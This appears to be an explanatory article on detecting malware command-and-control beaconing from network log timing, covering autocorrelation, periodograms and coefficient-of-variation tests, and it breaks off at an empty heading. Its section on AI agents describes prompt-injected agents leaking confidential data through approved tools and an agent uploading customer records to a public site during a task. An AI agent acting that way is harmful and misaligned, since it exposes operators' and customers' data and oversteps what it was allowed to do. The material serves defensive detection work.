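# Detecting command-and-control beaconing from connection timing, and whether it can flag unsanctioned callbacks from AI agents

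## What beaconing is and what a network log records

Beaconing is repeated outbound contact from a machine to the same destination, in which the machine reports in or asks for instructions. The term is used mostly in the study of malware. After malware infects a computer, its operator needs a channel for sending it orders and getting stolen data back, which is called command and control, or C2. MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, defines C2 as the techniques adversaries may use to communicate with systems they control inside a victim's network. *Botnet Detection Through Periodic Patterns in Command-and-Control Network Traffic* (Oškera, Koumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that virtually all the advanced persistent threats documented in ATT&CK (groups that work their way into a chosen target and stay there) rely on at least one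 C2 mechanism. Many of these channels use beaconing, which gives their connections a timing pattern that a defender can measure without reading the messages.

### Why the infected machine makes the call

Firewalls mostly prevent an operator from contacting an infected machine directly. A company's firewall typically blocks connections that begin outside the network and allows those that begin inside, because employees need to reach the web. Network address translation, which lets many machines share one public address, is a second obstacle because it leaves outsiders with no address for a particular machine. *Malware beaconing detection* (Tripathi, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Utah, explains that attackers therefore find it hard to push commands in, so the malware has to pull them. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (Oprea, Li and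 colleagues, 2014) reports that backdoors, the programs that give an intruder continuing access, almost always open the connection themselves. They usually use the web protocols HTTP or HTTPS, which most company firewalls let through.

With pulling, an operator's order waits until the next check-in. A short interval gives the operator nearly live control but leaves many log entries, while a long one leaves fewer entries but delays orders longer. A table that Tripathi reproduces from earlier work by Huynh, Ng and Do lists "keep-alive" intervals from 15 seconds, for the njRat malware family, to about four hours, for Sality.

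Most beacons carry very little data. The infected machine signals that it is still running and ready for commands, and the reply often contains none. A botnet is a group of infected machines under one operator. Oškera and colleagues ran 32 botnet programs from five families in isolated virtual machines and collected about 160,000 C2 connections. Ninety-five per cent of these connections contained ten packets or fewer, and were mostly bots re-establishing contact with their servers. A smaller cluster at around 40 packets consisted of connections that transferred some data, such as an order to attack.

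A beacon produces little traffic. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) examines a recording of traffic from three Windows machines, one of them infected with malware called IcedID. The infected machine contacted its server about every 302 seconds, with less than a second of variation, across at least 69 sessions. The uninfected machines produced far more traffic by logging in and looking up accounts, so sorting the recording by volume would have put the wrong computers first.

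### What encryption leaves visible

Most web traffic now travels under TLS, the encryption protocol that turns HTTP into HTTPS. TLS hides the content of a message but not its address, which routers need to deliver the packets. It does not change when the packets leave, and it does little to disguise how many bytes they contain. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) used a small test network to compare what sensors could record with and without decryption. With TLS intact, they recorded the opening handshake of each connection, the addresses and port numbers, and measurements such as timing and volume. With a decrypting proxy in the middle, the same sensors recovered terminal commands, database queries and file paths.

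The visible destination can differ from the real one, though. Domain fronting, a technique in MITRE's catalogue, puts one site's name in the readable part of the connection and another's in the encrypted request. It works when the same content delivery network hosts both sites. Other attackers relay their commands through a popular cloud service or social network that the victim's machines already contact every day. The log then records the service's address accurately, but the defender can learn little from it.

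### Flow logs, DNS logs and proxy logs

A flow is a log record of one network connection: its time, source, destination, duration and volume, without its content. The best-known format is NetFlow, which was developed by the equipment maker Cisco and can be produced by routers, switches and individual machines. Strictly, a NetFlow record covers packets travelling in one direction, so a conversation yields two records. Zeek, a free monitoring program formerly called Bro, writes a single summary for both directions. Haffey, Arlitt and Williamson (2018), in *Modeling, Analysis, and Characterization of Periodic Traffic on a Campus Edge Network*, used Zeek to log the University of Calgary's traffic for seven weeks and collected more than 15 billion connection summaries. A flow record gives a numeric address instead of a site's name, and many sites can share one address. It also lacks the name of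 the program that opened the connection, so a browser and malware on the same laptop appear under the same source. A monitor at the edge of a network, like Calgary's, misses connections between two machines inside it.

DNS logs supply the missing site name. The Domain Name System translates names into numeric addresses, and a DNS log lists which machine asked about which name, when, and what answer came back. It does not show whether a connection followed, how long it lasted or how much data it moved. Its timing is also less reliable, because a machine normally stores the answer and does not ask again until it expires, so malware that beacons every minute might generate one query an hour. Malware that connects straight to a numeric address generates no queries, but this seems to be less common. Oprea and colleagues looked at 14,915 indicators of attack on one large company's list and found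 that about 89 per cent were domain names.

A web proxy is a server through which an organisation routes its web requests, and its log is the most detailed of the three. The proxy logs that Oprea and colleagues obtained from a company with over 100,000 machines recorded the time, the source and destination addresses, the full web address of the page, the outcome of the request, the page that led to it, and the "user-agent", a line in which the requesting program identifies itself. A program can put any text in that line. A proxy log omits traffic that does not pass through the proxy, including most non-web traffic. If the proxy does not decrypt HTTPS, the log records the name of the site but not the page. Most of the company's machines received their network addresses dynamically, so the same source address could belong to different computers on different days, a problem that also affects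 flow and DNS logs.

None of these logs labels a connection as a beacon, and a single record is rarely enough to identify one. In Oškera and colleagues' data, 160,000 botnet connections contained only 2,458 distinct sequences of packet sizes and directions, and some of those sequences also appeared in ordinary traffic. The evidence has to come from the timing of a series of connections.

### Inter-arrival times

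Here is an invented flow log of eight connections from one office computer to one outside address, all on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS.

| Connection | Start | Duration (s) | Bytes sent | Bytes received | Seconds since previous start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 09:00:00 | 0.4 | 612 | 389 | – |
| 2 | 09:05:02 | 0.4 | 612 | 389 | 302 |
| 3 | 09:10:01 | 0.5 | 612 | 389 | 299 |
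| 4 | 09:15:04 | 0.4 | 612 | 389 | 303 |
| 5 | 09:20:00 | 0.4 | 612 | 389 | 296 |
| 6 | 09:25:03 | 6.2 | 1,940 | 48,310 | 303 |
| 7 | 09:30:01 | 0.4 | 612 | 389 | 298 |
| 8 | 09:35:02 | 0.4 | 612 | 389 | 301 |

The last column gives the inter-arrival times, which are the times between the starts of successive connections from one source to one destination. To compute them, Haffey and colleagues group the records that share a source, destination, protocol and destination port, sort each group by time, and subtract each start time from the next. They ignore the source port because it usually changes with every connection. The eight connections here give seven inter-arrival times, which total 2,102 seconds. The mean is about 300.3 seconds, and all seven are within five seconds of it. Connection 6 lasted longer and brought in much more data. It could be an operator's order arriving or, equally,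 a software updater that found an update, and there isn't enough information in the log to tell which.

Real logs have missing and duplicate records. If the record of connection 4 were missing, the list would contain one interval of 599 seconds instead of two of about 300. A duplicate record would add an interval close to zero. *Detecting periodic subsequences in cyber security data* (Price-Williams, Heard and Turcotte, 2017) reports both problems in login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory and accounts for them in its statistical model.

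### Two ways to keep a schedule

A program that makes contact "every five minutes" can schedule its contacts in two ways, which leave different traces. It can follow the clock, aiming for 09:05, 09:10, 09:15 and so on regardless of when the last contact happened, or it can wait five minutes after each contact before making the next. Price-Williams and colleagues call these fixed phase and fixed duration polling. OpenJDK's Java documentation makes the same distinction between "fixed-rate" timers, which follow the original schedule, and "fixed-delay" timers, which count from the previous run.

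Write P for the intended period, t₀ for the first contact and eₖ for the random error in the k-th contact after it. On the clock-tied schedule

tₖ = t₀ + kP + eₖ

and on the fixed-delay schedule

tₖ = tₖ₋₁ + P + eₖ, which works out as t₀ + kP + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ).

In the first formula each error affects one contact and then disappears. In the second, every error stays in the sum. The invented log above follows the clock-tied rule, with contacts between zero and four seconds late. Feeding the same delays into a fixed-delay program gives this:

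| Connection | Delay (s) | Start, tied to the clock | Start, fixed delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 09:00:00 | 09:00:00 |
| 2 | 2 | 09:05:02 | 09:05:02 |
| 3 | 1 | 09:10:01 | 09:10:03 |
| 4 | 4 | 09:15:04 | 09:15:07 |
| 5 | 0 | 09:20:00 | 09:20:07 |
| 6 | 3 | 09:25:03 | 09:25:10 |
| 7 | 1 | 09:30:01 | 09:30:11 |
| 8 | 2 | 09:35:02 | 09:35:13 |

After eight connections, the fixed-delay program is 13 seconds behind the clock and the clock-tied program is two seconds behind. If the errors are independent and average zero, with standard deviation σ, the fixed-delay program's distance from its original timetable has standard deviation σ√k after k intervals. If σ is three seconds, that is 30 seconds after 100 intervals, while the clock-tied program is still within about three seconds of its timetable.

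The fixed-delay program has steadier intervals than the clock-tied one. Each fixed-delay interval contains one timing error, so the intervals have standard deviation σ. Each clock-tied interval contains two, because a late contact lengthens the interval before it and shortens the one after, so the standard deviation is √2 times as large. Autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with a copy of itself shifted in time, shows a good match at a shift of one period on either schedule. But the fixed-delay schedule drifts, so its match becomes less clear as the shift grows to many periods. The Los Alamos logins that Price-Williams and colleagues analysed were of the fixed-delay type.

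The difference between the two is easier to see after a long stall. According to OpenJDK, a fixed-rate timer that has fallen behind runs two or more times in quick succession to catch up, which would appear in a flow log as a small burst after a silence. A fixed-delay timer resumes at its usual interval, so all its later runs are late.

### Jitter

Jitter is random variation in the interval between connections. The delays in the table are natural jitter, caused by a busy processor or a slow network. Malware authors also add jitter deliberately to make their beacons harder to find.

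Ordinary scheduled jobs can also include random delays. The manual for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, describes a setting that delays a job by a random amount, from zero to a maximum the administrator picks, so that similar jobs do not all start at once and overload something. The effect on the intervals between contacts depends on how the job is scheduled. If a five-minute timer is tied to the clock and has up to 60 seconds of random delay, the intervals fall between 240 and 360 seconds and average 300. If the program instead waits five minutes plus the random delay after each contact, they fall between 300 and 360 seconds and average 330.

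### AI agents and unsanctioned callbacks

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as searching the web, reading a file or sending a message, and tools carry them out. Many of these actions involve an outbound connection, and Sohail notes that a single task can generate dozens of requests in rapid succession. Some agents also have a heartbeat, a timer that wakes them at set intervals between tasks to check for work or instructions. One such agent, OpenClaw, wakes every 30 minutes by default. *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, Nous Research's documentation for another agent, gives the example of one that checks on a software deployment every ten minutes and reports meaningful changes. Heartbeats resemble beacons, which raises the question of whether methods for finding beacons could also find agents contacting places they should not.

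An unsanctioned callback is outbound contact that an AI agent makes without approval from the organisation running the network. The term covers situations that have little in common.

Sometimes nobody approved the agent. An employee installs one on a work laptop and connects it to a mailbox, and it begins contacting a model provider and whatever other services it needs. All of that contact is unsanctioned, even though the agent is doing what its user wants and the employer may already have a contract with the provider.

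In other cases, the organisation approved the agent but an outsider has redirected it. Language models take in instructions and data as the same stream of text, so an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that an agent will follow them, which is called indirect prompt injection. In Sohail's main scenario, a privileged company agent that has been attacked this way sends out confidential data through its ordinary tools, and its traffic has the same structure as a harmless agent's. In another, the attacker lists a malicious tool server in a public registry, and the agent calls it and leaks data in the request. That server will appear in a log as a new destination, but data can leave through an approved tool without one. Of the unsanctioned callbacks, these are the closest to traditional C2, because there may be a person at the far end with further instructions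 to give.

An unsanctioned callback may also involve no attacker and no unapproved software. Suppose an operator asks an approved agent to find out why a program keeps crashing, and the agent uploads the crash file, including customer records, to a public debugging site. The agent was pursuing its task, but in a way the operator did not intend. No one at the site is waiting for the agent to check in again, and it may never do so. If it contacts the site only once, there is no inter-arrival time to measure.

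## How autocorrelation finds a repeating connection

A flow log lists the start time of every connection but not the interval at which connections repeat. Autocorrelation can find that interval by comparing the record of a machine's connections with a copy of itself shifted in time. If the machine connects every 60 seconds, the two match well at shifts of 60, 120 and 180 seconds, and badly in between.

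### Counting connections in time bins

An analyst starts by grouping connections by source and destination, as when analysing inter-arrival times. A flow record does not show which end is the server, so Tripathi treats an address as a server if its two busiest ports receive at least 90 per cent of the flows sent to it, then groups the flows by server address, server port and client address. Most groups are too small to analyse. In the botnet recordings that Tripathi used, nearly 64 per cent of groups contained a single connection and more than 86 per cent fewer than five.

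The analyst then divides the observation time into N bins of equal width and counts the connections that start in each one. Write xₙ for the count in bin n and m for the average count. The sample autocorrelation at a lag of k bins is

rₖ = Σ (xₙ − m)(xₙ₊ₖ − m) ÷ Σ (xₙ − m)²

where the upper sum runs from n = 1 to N − k and the lower one from n = 1 to N. Each term in the upper sum is positive when two bins k apart are both above average or both below it, and negative when one is above and the other below. Dividing by the lower sum makes r₀ equal to 1.

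Subtracting the mean matters because a busy pair of machines would otherwise seem to match itself at every lag. GMT's *Find Periodicity Using Autocorrelation*, a tutorial for a mapping program, subtracts the mean from office temperature readings so that the result reflects the fluctuations rather than the building's overall warmth.

### A contact every 60 seconds

Suppose a machine contacts a server every 60 seconds for an hour, and the analyst uses 10-second bins. Of the 360 bins, 60 contain one contact and 300 contain none. The mean is 1/6, so after subtraction each bin with a contact has the value 5/6 and each empty bin has −1/6. The lower sum is 60 × 25/36 + 300 × 1/36 = 50.

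A lag of 6 bins is 60 seconds. Of the 354 pairs of bins that far apart, 59 have a contact in both bins and 295 have a contact in neither. The numerator is 59 × 25/36 + 295 × 1/36 = 49.17, so r₆ = 49.17/50, or about 0.98. It is below 1 only because the last six bins of the hour have no bin 60 seconds later to pair with.

At a lag of one bin, none of the 359 pairs contains two contacts. In 119 pairs, one bin has a contact and the other is empty, and each pair contributes −5/36. In the other 240, both bins are empty, and each pair contributes 1/36. The sum is −9.86, so r₁ is about −0.20. It is negative because the bin after a contact is always empty.

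| Lag (bins) | Lag (seconds) | Autocorrelation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 30 | −0.20 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 120 | 0.97 |
| 18 | 180 | 0.95 |
| 60 | 600 | 0.83 |

The analyst needs to know how large an autocorrelation chance alone could produce. If the counts in N bins were independent random numbers, the sample autocorrelation at any one lag would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, and about 95 per cent of values would fall within 1.96/√N of zero. For 360 bins that band is ±0.10, and the peak at lag 6 is more than nine times the upper limit.

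The band applies to one lag at a time, so an analyst who checks 180 lags of pure noise should expect about nine values to fall outside it. Real traffic also isn't independent noise. Opening a web page can start dozens of connections within a few seconds, which produces large positive autocorrelations at short lags even without a repeating pattern. Those values fade as the lag grows, whereas a beacon's peaks recur at multiples of its period. The period is therefore the shortest lag in a series of evenly spaced peaks.

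Some systems use a stricter threshold than the noise band. *Identifying malicious hosts involved in periodic communications* (Apruzzese, Marchetti and colleagues, 2017) analysed a network of nearly ten thousand machines, using five-minute bins over one day. The 288 bins give a noise band of ±0.12, but the method required peaks of at least 0.30. It also required low values between the peaks, because the target traffic was noisy and its peaks were modest. One of the method's two rules accepts a series if, among lags of up to about 4.8 hours, at least two autocorrelation values reach 0.30 and at least two are at or below 0.15.

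Apruzzese and colleagues count the bytes in each bin instead of the connections. This helps separate beacons that exchange different amounts of data, but one large transfer can dominate the calculation. In the invented log of the previous section, seven connections moved about a kilobyte each and one moved about 50 kilobytes. Counting connections gives all eight the same weight, but if the bins held bytes, nearly all the variation would come from the largest connection, and no other is large enough to match it.

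### Why the list of intervals does not work the same way

Autocorrelation can find a perfect beacon in the connection counts but not in the inter-arrival times, because the start times repeat while the intervals between them do not vary at all. The two uses are easy to confuse. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) lists the "periodicity" of the inter-arrival times among its features for finding beacons and treats a periodic sequence of them as the sign of a beacon, which, taken literally, is the wrong test. It also lists a low standard deviation of the intervals, which is a sound test.

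For a simple beacon, the period is the average of the intervals between connections. Autocorrelation begins by subtracting the average, so applying it to the intervals removes the period. The remaining variation depends on how the program schedules its connections.

If every interval is exactly 60 seconds, every deviation from the mean is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and the autocorrelation is undefined.

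If the program waits a fixed time P after each contact, with an independent error eₖ each time, interval k is P + eₖ. The intervals are then independent, so their true autocorrelation is zero at every nonzero lag. The same is true for contacts at completely random times, whose intervals are also independent.

If the program follows the clock, its contacts come at tₖ = t₀ + kP + eₖ, and the interval that ends at contact k is

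dₖ = tₖ − tₖ₋₁ = P + eₖ − eₖ₋₁

The next interval is dₖ₊₁ = P + eₖ₊₁ − eₖ. The error eₖ appears in both intervals with opposite signs. If the errors are independent with variance σ², each interval has variance 2σ² and neighbouring intervals have covariance −σ². The autocorrelation at lag 1 is therefore −σ²/(2σ²) = −1/2. Intervals further apart share no error, so the autocorrelation is zero at all longer lags.

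The value of −1/2 indicates the type of schedule but not the time between contacts, so it would be the same for a beacon that makes contact every minute and one that makes contact every day. Estimating it also takes a long list of intervals. Both versions of the invented log from the previous section, clock-tied and fixed-delay, give about −0.85 at lag 1, because each has only seven intervals and the delays happen to alternate between small and large.

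The autocorrelation of the interval list does have a peak when a program repeats a pattern of different waits. For example, intervals of 10, 10, 600, 10, 10, 600 seconds and so on produce a peak at lag 3, which means three connections, not three seconds. The autocorrelation of the binned counts for the same traffic peaks at 620 seconds, the length of the whole cycle.

Nagarajan, Di Troia and colleagues used lists of this type in *Autocorrelation Analysis of Financial Botnet Traffic*. They listed features of each packet, such as its length or flags, in order of arrival, and found a period of 2 in the web traffic of the Citadel botnet. The botnet sent and received similar requests and responses repeatedly. That repetition could help identify the program, but it would look the same whether the exchanges came every second or every hour.

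In *Network traffic classification based on periodic behavior detection* (2022), Koumar and Čejka also ran autocorrelation on lists in record order, including packet counts, byte counts and time differences, and acknowledged that this neglects time. A lag of two records equals two seconds only if the records are one second apart. Koumar and Čejka used the results only as candidate periods, which they then checked with a method that uses the real timestamps.

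### The periodogram

The periodogram measures how much of a series' variation lies at each frequency. For a frequency of f cycles per bin it is

I(f) = (1/N) | Σ (xₙ − m) e^(−2πifn) |²

The exponential works like a clock hand that turns f times per bin. Each contact adds an arrow pointing the same way as the hand at that moment. If the hand turns once per period, it points the same way at every contact, so the arrows line up and their sum is long. At most other speeds, the arrows point in all directions and largely cancel.

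Analysts normally evaluate it at the frequencies 1/N, 2/N, 3/N and so on up to 1/2, which correspond to one, two, three and so on complete cycles in the record. In the worked example, the frequency 60/360 is one cycle every six bins, or every 60 seconds. At that frequency, all 60 arrows point in the same direction, so I = 60²/360 = 10.

But a hand that turns two or three times per period is also in the same position at every contact. The periodogram therefore has equally high peaks, called harmonics, at 120/360 and 180/360 (periods of 30 and 20 seconds), and is zero at all the other frequencies. In *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram*, VanderPlas (2017) states the general rule that evenly spaced spikes in time transform into evenly spaced spikes in frequency. Choosing the highest peak would not identify the period in this example, because all three peaks are the same height.

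The periodogram and the autocorrelation contain the same information in different forms. If s² is the variance of the counts,

I(f) = s² [1 + 2 Σ rₖ cos(2πfk)]

with the sum running from k = 1 to N − 1. A frequency has high power when the autocorrelations are large and positive at the lags where the cosine is near 1, which are the multiples of the period. In the example s² is 5/36, so the peak of 10 is 72 times the variance.

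### Walker's test for the largest peak

Every periodogram has a highest peak, even one computed from noise. Walker's test gives the probability that noise would produce a peak at least as high as the one observed.

For independent, normally distributed noise with variance s², the power at a single frequency exceeds a level z with probability e^(−z/s²). The powers at M different frequencies from the standard set are independent, so the probability that all of them stay below z is (1 − e^(−z/s²))ᴹ. The probability that at least one exceeds z is

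p = 1 − (1 − e^(−z/s²))ᴹ

and solving for z gives the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate α:

z = −s² ln[1 − (1 − α)^(1/M)]

*Significance Tests for Periodogram Peaks* (Frescura, Engelbrecht and Frank, 2007) derives this formula for astronomers looking for oscillations in stars. The number of independent frequencies, M, is about half the number of bins, or 180 in the worked example. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent then gives a threshold of 8.2 times the variance. The threshold for a single frequency chosen in advance would be only 3.0 times the variance, because searching 180 frequencies gives noise more chances to produce a high peak. The observed peaks, at 72 times the variance, are well above the 8.2 threshold.

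For a perfectly regular beacon, the ratio of peak to variance is N/(p − 1), where p here is the number of bins per period. When p is large, this is roughly the number of contacts. A day of one-second bins has 43,200 frequencies and a threshold of about 13.6, so even a perfectly regular beacon has to make about 14 contacts to pass the test. Malware that makes contact every four hours, as Sality does, makes only six contacts a day and would take about two and a half days to pass.

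Counts that pass the test are unlikely to be pure noise, but Frescura and colleagues warn that passing doesn't prove there is a period at that frequency. For example, a burst of web browsing can pass. The exponential formula is also only approximate here, because the counts are mostly zeros and ones and don't follow a normal distribution.

Harmonics also reduce sensitivity, because they divide a beacon's power among several peaks and the test uses only one. *Searching data for periodic signals* discusses this problem for Fisher's test, which is closely related to Walker's and compares the largest peak with the total power. Fisher's test is the most powerful test available for a single frequency. Siegel's modified version adds up the excess of all the large peaks. In simulations, it was only slightly weaker than Fisher's with one periodic signal and substantially stronger with two or three.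 A train of short contacts, with its harmonics, looks more like the case with several signals.

### Finding candidates, then confirming them

Tripathi uses the periodogram to find candidate periods, then autocorrelation to confirm or reject them. This follows a design by Vlachos, Yu and Castelli for time series in general.

Tripathi sets the threshold for candidates by shuffling instead of using Walker's formula. The program puts the bins into random order, which keeps the number of contacts but destroys any schedule, and records the highest power in the shuffled series. It repeats this 100 times and uses the 99th percentile of the recorded powers as the threshold. Any frequency in the original series with more power than that becomes a candidate. This method doesn't assume that noise is normally distributed. But shuffling also breaks up bursts, so bursty traffic without a schedule can still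 exceed the threshold.

The program then discards periods of two bins or less and periods of half the record or more. For each remaining candidate, it computes the autocorrelation at the matching lag and keeps the candidate only if the value is high enough. If no candidates remain, it treats the series as non-periodic. *Detection of Beaconing Behavior in Network Traffic*, an IBM patent (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2017), describes much the same sequence.

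In the worked example, the periodogram has equally strong peaks at 60, 30 and 20 seconds. The autocorrelation is 0.98 at a lag of 60 seconds but −0.20 at 30 and 20 seconds, so the confirmation step keeps only the 60-second period.

Autocorrelation also corrects the periodogram's poor resolution at long periods. The periodogram of an hour-long record includes only whole numbers of cycles per hour, so its periods are limited to 3,600 seconds, 1,800, 1,200, 900, 720 and so on. A beacon with a period of 1,000 seconds falls between 900 and 1,200. The autocorrelation has a value for every lag, so with 10-second bins it can place the period to within about 10 seconds. To find that period, a program has to search the lags around each candidate from the periodogram, not only the nearest lag.

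Autocorrelation on its own has the opposite weakness, because in the example it peaks at 60 seconds and at every multiple of 60, and a program has to select the period from among those peaks. The periodogram has no peak at 120 or 180 seconds, so those multiples never become candidates. Tripathi also gives computing time as a reason for not testing every lag, although a fast algorithm can reduce it considerably.

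### The coefficient of variation

The coefficient of variation (CoV) is the standard deviation of the inter-arrival times divided by their mean, and calculating it requires no bins or frequencies. A perfectly regular beacon has a CoV of zero. Contacts at random times with a constant average rate have a CoV of about 1, because the standard deviation of their intervals equals the mean. The seven intervals in the invented log have a standard deviation of 2.7 seconds and a CoV of 0.009.

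*Visualizing BACnet data to facilitate humans in building-security decision-making* (2015) applies such a rule to BACnet, a protocol that connects heating, lighting and other building equipment. It classes traffic as periodic if the standard deviation is a small fraction of the mean, for example less than 20 per cent, and as sporadic if the standard deviation is between half and twice the mean. Any other traffic is left unclassified.

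Haffey and colleagues normally use the variance of the intervals without dividing by the mean. They require at least four connections and a variance below 0.5, which for times in seconds means a standard deviation of about 0.7 seconds. The invented log has a variance of 7.2 and would fail, even though its intervals vary by less than 1 per cent. An absolute limit suits short periods but is very strict for long ones, and their search covered periods from 10 seconds to 12 days. They chose the limit from a day of traffic, in which the share of series classed as periodic rose quickly as the limit approached 1, slowly from 1 to 10, and rapidly again above 10. They suspected that many of the series added above 10 were false positives.

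A database can compute the CoV in one pass through the sorted times, but missing records can raise it sharply. Removing connection 4 from the invented log raises its CoV from 0.009 to 0.35. If a fraction q of the records of a perfectly regular beacon goes missing at random, the CoV of a long list is √q, so losing 4 per cent of the records is enough to reach the 20 per cent limit.

The binned autocorrelation is much less sensitive to missing contacts. If one of the 60 contacts in the worked example is missing from the middle of the hour, the value at lag 6 falls from 0.98 to 0.96. If a tenth of them are missing at random, the value falls to about 0.87, while the CoV rises to about 0.32.

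The CoV also ignores the order of the intervals. The repeating pattern of 10, 10 and 600 seconds is an exact schedule, but its CoV is about 1.35, which is higher than for random contacts. Hu and colleagues report that some malware combines short intervals for establishing contact with much longer dormant ones. A low CoV is therefore good evidence of a simple schedule, but more complicated schedules can have a high CoV.

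### Choosing the bin width

A bin must be at most half as long as the period. With wider bins, the count can be the same in every bin or show a false period. The IcedID infection in the previous section made contact about every 302 seconds. In 300-second bins, each contact would fall two seconds later in its bin than the one before, so one bin would be empty after every 150 contacts, or about every 12.6 hours. Every other bin would hold one contact, so the only period in the series would be those 12.6 hours.

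Bins narrower than this limit can still give the wrong period if they don't divide the true one evenly. If contacts occur exactly every 64 seconds and the bins are 10 seconds wide, successive contacts are sometimes six bins apart and sometimes seven, so the peak splits into 0.52 at lag 6 and 0.28 at lag 7. Five periods span exactly 32 bins, so the highest peak, 0.91, is at 320 seconds instead of 64. Four-second bins would solve the problem, but an analyst who doesn't yet know the period can't choose the bin width to match.

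One-second bins avoid most of these errors, but they require more computation and scatter contacts that arrive slightly early or late into separate bins. The method in Hu and colleagues' patent therefore searches at several bin widths. It starts with one-second bins for each day, then merges them into bins of 10 or 60 seconds for records that cover weeks or months. A merged bin records only whether any contact occurred, which loses little information for a slow beacon because it rarely makes contact twice in a minute.

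### How long to watch

A longer record contains more contacts and gives narrower peaks in the periodogram. VanderPlas explains that a peak's width is inversely proportional to the length of the observation, so watching for ten times as long lets an analyst distinguish frequencies ten times closer together. A five-minute window can't show that a ten-minute beacon repeats. Oškera and colleagues tried windows from five minutes to an hour and classed more series as periodic as the windows got longer.

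Very long records also cause problems, because people take laptops home, networks fail and programs restart. Haffey and colleagues found that hourly logs were cleaner but could not reveal long periods, while a single seven-week log obscured many shorter-lived periodic series. Combining results from logs of different lengths gave them more than twice as many periodic series as the seven-week log alone. *BAYWATCH*, by Hu, Jang and colleagues, also treats long-term analysis at several levels of detail as a requirement. They applied their method to more than 30 billion web proxy events from five months.

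A restart can disrupt the periodogram more than the autocorrelation. Suppose the machine in the worked example restarts after half an hour and then makes contact on the half-minute instead of the minute. The arrows from the second half-hour point in the opposite direction to those from the first and cancel them, so the power at 60 seconds drops to zero. Two smaller peaks appear at about 59 and 61 seconds. The autocorrelation at lag 6 hardly changes, because nearly all the pairs it compares lie on the same side of the restart. At longer lags, more pairs span the restart, so those peaks shrink more.

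### Gaps in the log and uneven sampling

A count of zero can mean that the machine made no contact or that the logging system failed. The standard formulas treat both as no contact. *Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes how university logging systems lose records under heavy load and how network address translation hides individual machines, so that the series for one source and one destination breaks into pieces.

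They address this by combining the contacts from all machines to each domain name, since a sum of signals with the same period still has that period. The sum is noisier, so they first extract its fastest-varying component, then apply shuffling, Fourier analysis and autocorrelation in turn. On a month of campus traffic, this method classed 13,837 domain names as periodic, compared with 10,841 for Hu and colleagues' algorithm and none for a detector based on simple statistics. Most of the traffic was unlabelled, so the higher count does not show that the extra detections were correct.

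Another option is the Lomb-Scargle periodogram, which does not require evenly spaced data. Astronomers use it because they can't observe a star continuously. VanderPlas gives the example of an object whose brightness was measured 280 times in five and a half years, or about once a week. The periodogram showed that the pattern of brightness repeated every 2.58 hours.

As *Estimating Unknown Cycles in Geophysical data* (2019) explains, the method amounts to fitting a sine wave to the data by least squares at each trial frequency. With values yₙ at times tₙ, after subtracting their mean, it is

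P(f) = ½ { [Σ yₙ cos 2πf(tₙ − τ)]² ÷ Σ cos² 2πf(tₙ − τ) + [Σ yₙ sin 2πf(tₙ − τ)]² ÷ Σ sin² 2πf(tₙ − τ) }

The offset τ depends on the frequency and the sampling times, and it keeps the result the same if all the times shift by the same amount. For evenly spaced data, the method reduces to the ordinary periodogram, apart from a constant factor that depends on the definition. An analyst can leave out the bins affected by a logging failure and fit the rest, without treating the gap as a time with no connections.

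Koumar and Čejka apply it directly to flow records, using the number of packets or bytes as the value at each start time. If every contact in a beacon has the same size, subtracting the mean leaves only zeros and there is nothing to fit. VanderPlas deals with measured values and explicitly sets aside data that consist of event times. The information about the period is in the silences between contacts, which a list of flow records does not include. Binning the contacts first puts the silences back in as zeros.

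Testing the peaks is also harder with uneven sampling. Koumar and Čejka use the false-alarm formula given above and cite Frescura and colleagues for it, but Frescura and colleagues stress that uneven sampling removes the independent frequencies on which the formula depends. They mention a numerical search by Koen that never found more than two mutually uncorrelated frequencies. They recommend repeatedly simulating noise at the actual sampling times to see how high its largest peak usually is. Oškera and colleagues also use the formula, so the stated significance level should be read as approximate.

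### Computing cost

A day of one-second bins contains 86,400 values. Computing the autocorrelation directly at every lag takes about 3.7 billion multiplications for one source-destination pair. The fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that computes all the frequencies together, needs on the order of a million steps. A second transform then converts the periodogram into the autocorrelation at every lag, provided the program pads the series with zeros before the first transform so that its end does not wrap around to its beginning. Repeating the candidate step on a hundred shuffled copies of the series multiplies the computation for that step by a hundred.

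The number of series is often the larger problem. Apruzzese and colleagues had up to 1.9 million pairs of internal and external machines in a day, and that many pairs are easier to process with 288 bins each than with 86,400. Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare their algorithm with another, RobustPeriod, but the available implementation took about a minute per series. Their campus data included more than 500,000 domain names a day, so one processor would have needed almost a year to analyse one day's traffic.

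Large systems reduce computation by discarding some series before computing any transform. Tripathi removes groups with too few connections, and the method in Hu and colleagues' patent removes sources and destinations on a list of known harmless ones. A CoV limit could also filter series early, but a strict one would discard regular beacons whose logs have gaps. Accepting a series early because its CoV is low is safer than rejecting one because its CoV is high.

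## The case for timing: malware that kept a schedule

An infected machine has to fetch its orders, and the simplest way to program this is to have it check a server at fixed intervals. In *Periodic Behavior in Botnet Command and Control Channels Traffic*, AsSadhan, Moura and Lapsley (2009) trace the regularity of botnet traffic to this pre-programmed check. In *BotSniffer*, Gu, Zhang and Lee (2008) add that the command-and-control channel is relatively stable and unlikely to change between variants of a bot. They consider it the weakest link of a botnet, because an operator who loses the channel loses control of the machines.

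Recent recordings support this. Oškera and colleagues list the length of each of their 32 botnet recordings and the number of C2 connections in it. Dividing the length by the number of connections gives an average of 60.0 seconds per connection for two programs from the Gafgyt family, recorded for 138 and 30 hours, and 59.8 seconds for a program from the Mirai family, recorded for 150 hours. An average does not prove that the individual intervals were regular, but a one-minute timer would produce these figures, and it is hard to think of another explanation. Of two other Mirai programs, one averaged a connection every four seconds and the other about every five minutes.

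### What timing offers a defender

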